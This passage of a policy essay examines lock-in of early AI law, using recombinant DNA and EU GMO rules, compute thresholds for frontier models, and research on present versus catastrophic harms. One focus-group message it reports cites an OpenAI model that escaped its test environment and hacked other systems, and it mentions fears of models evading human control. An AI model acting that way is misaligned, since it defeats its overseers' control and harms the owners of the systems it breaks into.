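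Page also separates effects on the next outcome from effects on the long run. If the number of possible laws is finite, lawmakers can get from any of them to any other, and the odds of each move stay the same, then by a theorem in probability the starting point eventually stops mattering. An early mistake might shape AI law for ten years and have no effect after fifty. That would reassure someone worried about consumer prices, but not people who expect dangerous AI within ten years, because they care mostly about that period.

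### Rules that change without a fresh start

A rival school of political science holds that accounts of path dependence make institutions look too stable. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen argue that institutions often change in small steps that add up to major change. Streeck and Thelen had earlier complained, in *Introduction* (2005), that scholars either understate how much change has occurred or dismiss it as minor adjustment that keeps the old system going.

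Scholars have described several ways that rules change, and three of them matter for AI law. In layering, lawmakers add new provisions to old ones. In drift, the text stays the same while circumstances or enforcement alter its effect. An example would be a compute threshold that lawmakers leave alone while companies learn to train dangerous models with less computation. In displacement, lawmakers remove the old rule and replace it, as Colorado did with its 2026 law.

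Drift can change a rule's effect while its text stays the same. If an agency loses half its inspectors, the law it enforces becomes weaker even though nobody voted to change it. Drift can also extend a rule to things its drafters had never heard of. Layering, or adding new provisions to an existing law, can both reduce and increase lock-in. It lets lawmakers correct a law without repealing it, but each new provision tends to use the old definitions, so removing those definitions later means rewriting more of the text.

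Streeck's complaint is a warning for people who believe in framing lock-in. They can always find some idea that survived in a heavily amended law and conclude that nothing important has changed. If every amendment counts as evidence of deeper continuity, no history could show that a framing was easy to change.

### Gene splicing in America, modified crops in Europe

Two cases from biotechnology suggest what makes an early rule last. The American case began when scientists warned about the risks of their own work. By 1973 they could splice DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might accidentally turn a harmless bacterium into one that caused epidemics. They paused certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California and recommended safety precautions matched to the hypothetical danger of each experiment. On 23 June 1976 the US National Institutes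 of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for its own laboratories and the researchers it funded (NIH 1976). These required containment ranging from an ordinary laboratory at the lowest level to airlocks and protective clothing at the highest.

The guidelines were premature in that the hazards were conjectural, and they also contained mistakes. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* (1979) that within six months they clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic.

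Yet the guidelines stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. The NIH had said it would revise them often but had written no procedure for doing so. It published a proposed revision in September 1977 and held a two-day hearing that December. Then the staff of the health secretary, Joseph Califano, took an interest, and his department held another hearing. Meanwhile one environmental group sued to stop all such research. The new version took effect in January 1979.

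The NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA included a procedure for changing the rules. Anyone could propose a change, but the proposal had to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before the NIH's advisory committee discussed it in public. The director then made the decision. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982), reports that the NIH republished the guidelines in full three times between January 1980 and July 1981. The first of these versions relaxed the containment requirements for many experiments with the standard *E. coli* strain, which about 80 per cent of studies used. By July 1981 the NIH had exempted research with that strain altogether.

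Scientists who had asked for the rules later helped to loosen them. In 1981 David Baltimore, one of the prominent scientists who had called on the NIH to write guidelines, proposed with a colleague making them a voluntary code. In February 1982 the committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that relaxed the rules but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

Europe's rules for genetically modified organisms (GMOs) lasted much longer. The EU adopted its main directive on releasing them into the environment in 2001, when breeders mostly modified crops by inserting genes from other species. CRISPR, a tool for making small, precise changes to DNA, arrived in 2012. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants altered with such newer techniques fell under the GMO rules. Drift had made the rules broader, since legislators had not changed the text to cover these techniques.

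The European Parliament did not give final approval to a different regime until 17 June 2026, after more than eight years of negotiation and debate, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). The new law divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Regulators will treat plants like conventional ones, after checking that they qualify, if they have only a limited number of changes of a kind that conventional breeding could have produced. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the existing GMO rules and still need a risk assessment and authorisation, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026).

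Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes this as a shift towards judging plants by their final genetic make-up instead of by how breeders made them. The change of framing is partial, because Parliament asked that plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides be kept out of the lighter category, and they are. Gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms also still have no route of their own, as *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) notes. The rules apply two years after they enter into force, so breeders must wait until 2028, about 27 years after the directive.

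### What made the difference

The most obvious reason an early rule becomes hard to change is its legal form. Fredrickson insisted on guidelines partly because an agency can revise them more easily than a law. Congress passed none of the twelve bills its members introduced between 1976 and 1979 to regulate recombinant DNA research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. If one of them had written the 1976 containment levels into law, Congress would have had to vote to relax them. In Europe, changing the GMO directive required a proposal from the Commission and agreement between Parliament and the member governments.

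But the first guidelines weren't a statute either, and the NIH still completed no revision of them in the thirty months before January 1979. In the next thirty months it completed three. The agency and the technology were the same, and the main difference in the document was that it now specified who could change it and how. This before-and-after comparison may be the most useful one, though it isn't clean, because evidence of safety was also building up and the political argument was dying down. Still, it suggests that a clear power to amend matters at least as much as whether a rule is a guideline or a law.

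Public opinion also differed between the two cases. Americans worried about gene splicing too, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held heated hearings about experiments at the local universities. But the experiments took place in laboratories, and the rules mostly burdened scientists, who had good access to the officials in charge. After several years without an accident, few people had a reason to keep defending strict rules for harmless bacteria. GMOs were food, and the dispute was about farming, labels and seed ownership as well as safety, so more safety data could not settle it. There was still opposition in 2026. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried a statement that Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders".

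Europe's GMO rules support the fear of lock-in less than they seem to. Many plant scientists would have written the rules differently. But if many voters and farmers would have kept them, the rules lasted partly because people wanted them, and Europe's legislature was doing its job by leaving them in place.

The two cases also differ in continent, decade and subject, and they are famous because one rule changed quickly and the other slowly. They can suggest causes but can't show how often early rules become hard to change. The EU amended its AI Act less than two years after it entered into force, so a European law on a new technology does not have to last as long as the GMO rules did.

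Gene splicing gives some support to another part of the fear. Fredrickson thought the scientists had behaved honourably, but wrote that their decision to proceed with caution "gave rise to dangerous overreaction and exploitation". He did not conclude that they should have kept quiet. He thought local governments would have restricted or banned the research if there had been no national guidelines, and he expected caution to be the right first response to the next uncertain risk as well.

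### Three tests for lock-in

An AI law can become entrenched in one respect and not in another, so it helps to ask three separate questions about it.

1. **Is the rule still law?** This needs an answer for each provision, because a statute can keep its name and lose its contents. The NIH's guidelines were still in force three decades later, but the strict containment rules for standard *E. coli* had gone within about five years.

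2. **Does it change conduct?** Companies may ignore a rule that is still law, in which case it does little harm and little good. They may also follow a rule that doesn't bind them. Most American companies that worked with spliced DNA chose to follow the NIH guidelines, although these formally covered only research with federal funding. The best evidence is a record of what companies did before and after the rule, and of whether they stopped when it changed.

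3. **Does it shape the next laws?** Here the thing to compare is definitions: what a later law covers, and which harm it addresses. Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow the American guidelines, and the EU's 2026 law still sends heavily edited plants to the old GMO regime. As with Colorado's two laws, a shared definition is not enough by itself. The best evidence would be lawmakers who say that they keep an old definition only because too many other rules, contracts or court decisions depend on it.

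## Rules tied to poorly understood risks: the compute threshold

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the US government about any AI model they trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Researchers call this kind of legal trigger a compute threshold. Officials worried about models that could help people make weapons or could evade human control. Several later laws used the same kind of trigger, and it is the clearest case of a rule that relies on a proxy for a poorly understood risk.

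### Why lawmakers counted operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts repeatedly as it processes text. Researchers had found that training a model with more computation reduced its errors in predicting text by an amount they could forecast, and that models with fewer errors were usually better at other tasks too. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, therefore argued that computation was the best available sign of which models deserved a regulator's attention. A company can estimate how much computation it will use before training starts, so a law can apply before anyone uses the model. The firm that supplies the computing power can check that figure without seeing the company's secrets. Computation also costs money, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies.

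Heim and Koessler accepted that a model's capabilities would be a better guide to its risks than the computation used to train it. But capabilities are much harder to measure, and a company can't test them until it has a model.

The sum itself is short. For most language models,

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. To predict the next token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The total is almost four times the EU's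 threshold of 10^25 but less than half of the American 10^26.

A regulator can also spot large training runs by the hardware they need. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 of them, and more in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed during training. Few organisations could use that many chips without a supplier or data centre operator noticing.

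### The thresholds

| Measure | Threshold (FLOP) | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 | The governor vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Enacted |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill (2026) | 10^25 | Circulating in Congress |

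No experiment had shown that danger begins at either threshold. Heim and Koessler wrote that the risk from models trained with any given amount of compute was highly uncertain. They also reported that training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would grow tenfold, the gap between the two thresholds, in about 20 months.

The thresholds also differ in legal effect. California defines a frontier model by the number alone, while the EU uses its number to create a presumption. The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products) "with systemic risk". Under the law's text, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* reproduces, a model above 10^25 is presumed to be in this class. The European Commission can also add a model below the line if its capabilities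 or impact are equivalent. A company can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above the line, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The EU can therefore correct misclassifications in both directions, although each correction takes a separate decision about a particular model.

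### Capable models below the line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that reaching a given level of capability takes about one-sixth as much computation each year as it did the year before. The researchers placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability and difficulty, so they could compare models that had never taken the same test.

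If that rate holds, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23, in three years, less than a twentieth of even the EU's threshold. That rate may be too high. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites research that found better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. Three years would include four such doublings, so the capability would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is still under both thresholds.

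The lower figure is also doubtful because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A developer with a small budget might gain little from a technique that saves a leading company a lot of money. The sixfold rate is therefore a better guide to how cheaply the leading companies can train their next model than to what a small laboratory could do in three years.

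On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, one of those companies, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In many cases the company used considerably less, and the totals include training after the initial run, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. California's SB 53 requires a company to publish certain information when it releases a new frontier model, but on these figures most of the year's Claude models were not frontier models under California law.

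"Most" leaves room for exceptions. One commenter on that post, Vladimir Nesov, thought the wording was consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more than 10^26. If they did, SB 53 still covers the company and its best systems but misses the ones just behind them. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument. As 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, explains, the company had been urging lawmakers since June to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. That change would cover more of Anthropic's own models, so it is hard to read the disclosure as an attempt to escape regulation.

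Kaplan also expects the problem to get worse. In the same account, he says a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need a lot of it to run experiments and generate training data. A threshold on a single training run doesn't count the compute used for experiments.

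### Computation that the count misses

Epoch AI, a research group, argued in a joint post with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter that lowering the compute threshold every year or two to account for better algorithms would probably not be enough, because companies have also changed how they train models. When the EU drafted its law, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90 to 99 per cent of the total computation. Other steps now contribute much more to a model's ability than they did then.

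In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3 per cent of the computation. Most rules count only the student's training, although much of what the student learns depends on the computation used to train the teacher. Companies also use existing models to write training text for new ones. The AI Act counts the computation used to generate this synthetic data, but Biden's order did not.

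Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. An operation spent this way adds far more ability than one spent on training a model to predict text, so even a regulator who counts all the computation may be misled. In Epoch AI's comparison of two OpenAI models on a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 scored 77 per cent, although the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the computation that had gone into GPT-4o. OpenAI had not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, so the comparison is partly guesswork. Access to tools such as a web browser or a coding environment can raise performance again with no further training.

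Experts who defended compute thresholds did not foresee this either. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the first stage of training. They noted that later fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much computation, and that the highest figure they knew of for a language model was about 14 per cent. They also thought that measuring it would be impractical. A year later *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote for the European Commission's research service, recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to adjusting the parameters of the released model. Heim and his co-authors remarked that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

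This case illustrates the fear of premature regulation about as well as any in AI law. A legislature that followed the advice of two of the best-informed people on the subject in 2024 would have written a counting rule that left out the fastest-growing part of training. The AI Act's drafters had chosen a broader count, covering all the activities meant to improve a model before release. Their choice has held up better than the experts' advice, so waiting for the experts would not have helped in this case.

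### Ordinary models above the line

The threshold also covers models that are no longer at the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. As training gets cheaper and budgets grow, training runs that only a few companies could afford in 2023 become routine. An Epoch AI projection led to a similar conclusion, that regulators must either raise a fixed threshold over time or cope with a large number of models. Kumar and Manning published their forecast before Kaplan's disclosure, and the numbers for 10^26 may be too high if leading companies need less computation than outsiders had assumed.

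How much this matters depends on what developers must do when a model exceeds the threshold. A hundred unnecessary notifications are a nuisance if developers only have to notify a regulator and run some tests, but a licence requirement could be a serious barrier for smaller companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made the second kind of complaint about Anthropic's draft bill, warning that it would eventually take in most of Silicon Valley, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

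On 30 November Sacks added that 10^25 was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Four days later Kaplan's figures showed that his comparison was wrong for most of one leading company's models. The two sides had been arguing over where to set the threshold without public knowledge of how much compute the models used. Sacks's point about small companies still holds, though a revenue test like California's would address much of his concern.

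Lowering the threshold would bring back capable models that use little computation, but it would also cover many more harmless ones. Raising it would exclude more models of both kinds. Kumar and Manning found that the number of models covered stays fairly steady if the law defines the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Erben and colleagues likewise suggested using the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, instead of trying to track a fixed level of ability. But under a relative threshold, the law would stop covering a model that could help make a pathogen once enough larger models existed, even though the model would be as dangerous as before.

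### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler would have expected most of these failures. They described the threshold as an "initial filter" for identifying which models regulators should examine, and said a company's obligations should depend on the results of tests and risk assessments. They warned that some models trained with little computation could pose significant risks, and that better algorithms would weaken the link between the amount of computation used to train a model and the risk it poses.

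This is a good answer to the complaint about harmless models, since a regulator can take a second look at any that the filter lets through. It is a weaker answer to Kaplan's figures, because the regulator takes no second look at models the filter has removed. Heim and Koessler expected the link to weaken gradually, leaving time to adjust, and criticised the researcher Sara Hooker, who had warned in 2024 that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Hooker's warning now looks closer to the truth for the 10^26 threshold, since within about three years a leading company was training most of its new models below it.

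No one has an obviously better measure than compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies pace their own progress by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that this ignores what the later stages add. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, while o3 scored 149. A limit between the two losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Companies could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss. Pachocki proposed a voluntary limit, but a legislature that replaced compute with his measure in law would be taking the same kind of risk.

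### Who can change the number

The EU's drafters expected the threshold to go out of date. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It makes these changes through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments block it. The American guidelines on gene splicing worked much better once they included a clear procedure for revision, and the AI Act has had one from the start.

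The Commission had not changed the 10^25 threshold by 27 July 2026, the date of the AI Act Service Desk's text, and the amendment to the AI Act that took effect that day also left it unchanged. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) had reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments wanted an update, that the Commission would not commit to one, and that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months. Bertuzzi saw a conflict between keeping the law current and keeping it predictable for companies. Deciding which way to move the threshold is also difficult, because the number of models above it is a reason to raise it and gains in efficiency are a reason to lower it.

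California gave its officials less power. SB 53 tells the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions each year and recommend changes, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards. This makes sense for companies that operate in several places, but it also means that an old threshold in one jurisdiction can keep another from changing its own.

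Both thresholds have drifted so far, quite sharply in California, but it is too early to call this lock-in. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began only in August 2026, and California's first review is not yet due. An amendment in 2027 would be ordinary maintenance, if rather late. If the Commission still has not acted after another year or two, even though experts and governments are asking it to and no new statute is needed, that would be fairly strong evidence that even an easily amended rule can become locked in.

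The 10^26 figure has already outlasted the order that first used it, since California and New York enacted it after Trump had revoked that order. They may have copied it because it was familiar, or because they still thought it was about right, as many people did before Kaplan published. Anthropic's draft departs from the figure, so the number can still change, but the draft keeps the method of counting operations.

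Waiting would have solved only part of this problem. Legislators who held off until 2026 would have known about reasoning training and could have written a better counting rule. They would still have had to choose a number, and if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that required 10^25 operations when the threshold was set there would require only a sixth as many a year later. A compute threshold goes out of date as fast as the technology improves, no matter when it is adopted, so the power to revise it and an official willing to use that power matter more than the year it became law.

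## Whether attention to present harms crowds out catastrophic risk

A compute threshold is at least meant to identify the models that could cause a catastrophe. Many early AI laws had other aims, such as making hiring fair or ensuring that people know when they are talking to a machine. Some safety researchers fear that these laws will crowd out legislation on catastrophic risk.

People who say that attention to present harms crowds out catastrophic risk could mean that the two compete for public concern, if people can worry about only so many things at once. They could also mean competition for legislative time and for the political will to pass a second AI bill after a hard fight over the first. Or they could mean that early legal definitions leave catastrophic risks out. Once "high-risk" AI means software that sorts job applicants, a model that could help someone make a pathogen may not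 fit the category. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A survey can show whether worrying about bias makes people worry less about pandemics, but not whether a committee has time for another bill.

### The same complaint in reverse

For at least ten years, people who work on present harms have made the opposite complaint, that talk of catastrophic risk distracts from those harms. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (quoted in Baum 2016). In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public debate about risk, quotes the editorial and asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*,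 the UK House of Lords also said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, although its committee did not rule out catastrophe.

Both complaints depend on attention being scarce, and both could be true at once. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophy paper, questions each step of the complaint about extinction talk, including whether such talk caused any rise in AI investment and whether that rise took anything away from work on present harms. It offers ChatGPT as a simpler explanation for the investment, but accepts that some distraction is possible if people discuss only abstract future systems and play down current harms.

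Safety researchers who complain about bias laws likewise have to show that the laws cost them something.

### Headlines about extinction

The best experimental evidence is about public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

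Each participant in the main groups saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms, and a third only about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

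The table gives the change in average rating among people who read about existential risks.

| What participants rated | Scale | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
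| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, the usual 5 per cent significance threshold would produce three or four false positives by chance, so they adjusted for this. After the adjustment, only three of the eight results in the table are statistically significant: both results for existential harm, and the February rise for immediate harm.

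The only hint of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and did not recur in June. The June result was fairly precise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, calculated from its size and p-value (0.45). If the headlines did make people take the impact of present harms less seriously, the fall was probably no more than about a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale.

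This is good evidence against the complaint that Crawford and *Nature* made, at least as a claim about ordinary readers. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treats the study as settling the question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, is more careful, noting that institutions might still neglect present harms when they set agendas, hand out funding or decide which experts to consult.

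The study has a more basic limitation as a test of the safety researchers' fear that reading about bias lowers concern about extinction, because it mainly tests whether reading about existential risk lowers concern about immediate harms. Some of Hoes and Gilardi's participants read only about immediate harms, and data from that group could help test the fear, but the regressions in the article are all for the existential headlines. Their result makes the effect the safety researchers fear less likely but doesn't rule it out. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

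Rating scales also let people report high concern about every risk. Someone can rate both bias and extinction ten out of ten, but a voter who writes to a representative about one may not write about the other.

### When people have to choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare messages about AI. In October 2025, each person saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall.

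The result shows which subject is easier to campaign on, but it can't show that concern about jobs reduces concern about extinction, because a forced choice makes the two compete. Extinction's last place is also less discouraging than it seems for people worried about catastrophe, because messages about weapons of mass destruction were a separate category and did moderately well. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic can campaign on that threat without talking about human extinction.

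Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public behind AI safety policy, think everyday worries can create demand for wider rules. They point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the well-publicised extinction warnings of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, alongside news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. If they are right, present harms are what first get people interested in AI regulation.

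In the summer of 2026, the polling firm Engagious found some support for this in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who reacted to messages about AI risk (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). A message worked with all the groups if it began with current problems such as jobs and privacy, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are small, and people who approve of a message won't necessarily press for a law. The public's interest might also not extend beyond jobs and chatbots. But neither study gives safety researchers a reason to wish that the public worried less about present harms.

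### Definitions that fit one kind of harm

The complaint about definitions is correct, though limited. Colorado's definition of "consequential decision" does not cover helping someone make a pathogen, and California's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes almost all unfair hiring. Each law would need a new definition to cover the harms the other addresses.

Legislatures can still write a separate law on catastrophic risks, and several are trying. According to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, legislators in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah introduced bills on catastrophic risks from the most capable models. The Massachusetts bill reproduces California's text. Illinois already regulated the use of AI in video interviews for jobs, and its legislators proposed a new bill for catastrophic risks instead of extending that law.

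A narrow definition could still do harm if lawmakers or judges treated it as the meaning of "AI risk" in general. Lawmakers borrow from one another, and Colorado's 2024 law drew on frameworks similar to the EU's, according to the AI policy site DU CAID. But the Massachusetts bill suggests that people who want a law on catastrophic risk now have their own text to copy. The old definitions would hinder them mainly through a lack of political will, if a legislature decided that it had already dealt with AI.

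### Whether the same measures serve both

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that it was a mistake to treat near- and long-term concerns as unconnected. Policies and collaborations developed for today's problems could affect how well society handles more powerful systems later, and people working on present harms could use forecasts from those studying long-term risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds a more direct connection, arguing that the harm AI already does to society can make other existential risks worse.

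Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed a way for the two groups to work together without settling their differences. They used the concept of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples.

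For AI, they suggested rules on military uses, measures against disinformation, and joint research on practical questions, such as whether publicly naming a biased or unsafe product makes the company fix it. A campaigner might support the disinformation measures to protect the next election, while a safety researcher might support them because a society that can't agree on facts would handle a dangerous technology badly.

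Stix and Maas shared the fear that early framings would harden, but unlike people who wanted to wait, they thought the two groups should cooperate soon, while the framings were still flexible. They worried that officials might come to see a divided field as a set of interest groups. They contrasted a public quarrel over nanotechnology in 2003, which left a caricature of the field, with the work of scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems. Those scientists kept to a few concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. These two cases fit the argument, but many other things affected both outcomes.

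They acknowledged that an agreement of this kind can break down when circumstances change, or end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. They also warned that the two sides could settle on a principle so vague that nobody has to do anything. To avoid that, they advised agreeing on concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

But the two agendas differ most in their concrete measures. Suppose a hiring tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. An auditor learns something about the tool's fairness by dividing 30 per cent by 40 per cent to get 0.75. That number has no bearing on whether a model can help with a cyberattack. To find that out, testers have to give the model parts of the task and judge the results, which takes security experts instead of employment statisticians and has to be funded separately from hiring audits.

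Institutions built to address present harms carry over to catastrophic risk better than tests do. A legal power to demand a company's records is useful for both, and so are officials who know how companies build and change their models. An incident-reporting office could also take reports on both, but it would learn about discrimination from complaints by people a system has already harmed, while to help prevent a catastrophe it would need reports of near misses. The argument that the two agendas help each other is therefore plausible for agencies and weak for audits, and so far it rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

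### Legislators' time

Legislators have less attention to spare than the public does, because each bill needs hearings, staff work and votes. In late 2021, two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to test what would catch legislators' attention, emailing about 7,300 of them in US states (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, some gave expert information, and some only introduced the think tank. Each email also framed AI as either an economic and geopolitical matter or a social and ethical one, which made six versions.

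The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the plain introduction, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, according to their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. These increases are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain email, about 134 would have responded to a story. The ethical and economic framings did equally well.

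So legislators will open an email about a present harm. But none of the framings was about catastrophe, and legislators' clicking a link doesn't show that they would vote for a bill. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to engage, which bears on crowding out, but only loosely. Passing a first AI law may reduce legislators' interest in more, or those in states with AI laws may already have had the information.

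*Is technology governance changing* (2024) found that the public influenced policymakers' attention to AI only when it discussed economic effects, not ethics. If that still holds, public worry about biased software takes up little of policymakers' attention.

Counts of state AI bills don't establish whether attention to present harms crowds out catastrophic risk. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, report that state legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and that 38 states enacted about 100 laws. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study*, classified 61.7 per cent of state AI bills as regulatory and a quarter as purely procedural, such as bills to set up a task force. The number of procedural bills shows that legislatures have time to introduce bills, but they may still lack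 time for committee hearings, or members willing to fight the technology industry more than once.

If legislators regulate present harms first, party politics could make catastrophic risks harder to regulate later. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey of 129 state legislators with four case studies of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The early laws drew support from both parties, partly because AI was not yet associated with either. That support narrowed as legislators linked AI to issues already associated with one party, and as lobbying became better organised. A bill about discrimination could therefore lead Republicans to oppose AI regulation before legislators considered a bill about pathogens.

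The survey's response rate was about 2 per cent, and the case studies covered laws from 2019 to 2022, before state bills commonly addressed catastrophic risk. The process could also help the safety researchers. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so a bill framed around national security might avoid the associations of an earlier bill about bias.

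California required some bots to identify themselves years before it passed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, so an early law on a present harm does not always prevent a later one on catastrophe. Whether the early law delays or weakens the later one is still untested. A test could compare how soon states with an early law on bias, and similar states without one, acted on catastrophic risk. The results would be hard to interpret, because states inclined to regulate technology will tend to pass both kinds of law. For now, safety researchers have little reason to fear public concern about present harms, but they can't rule out that a hard-fought bias bill will reduce the votes for a law on catastrophic risk.

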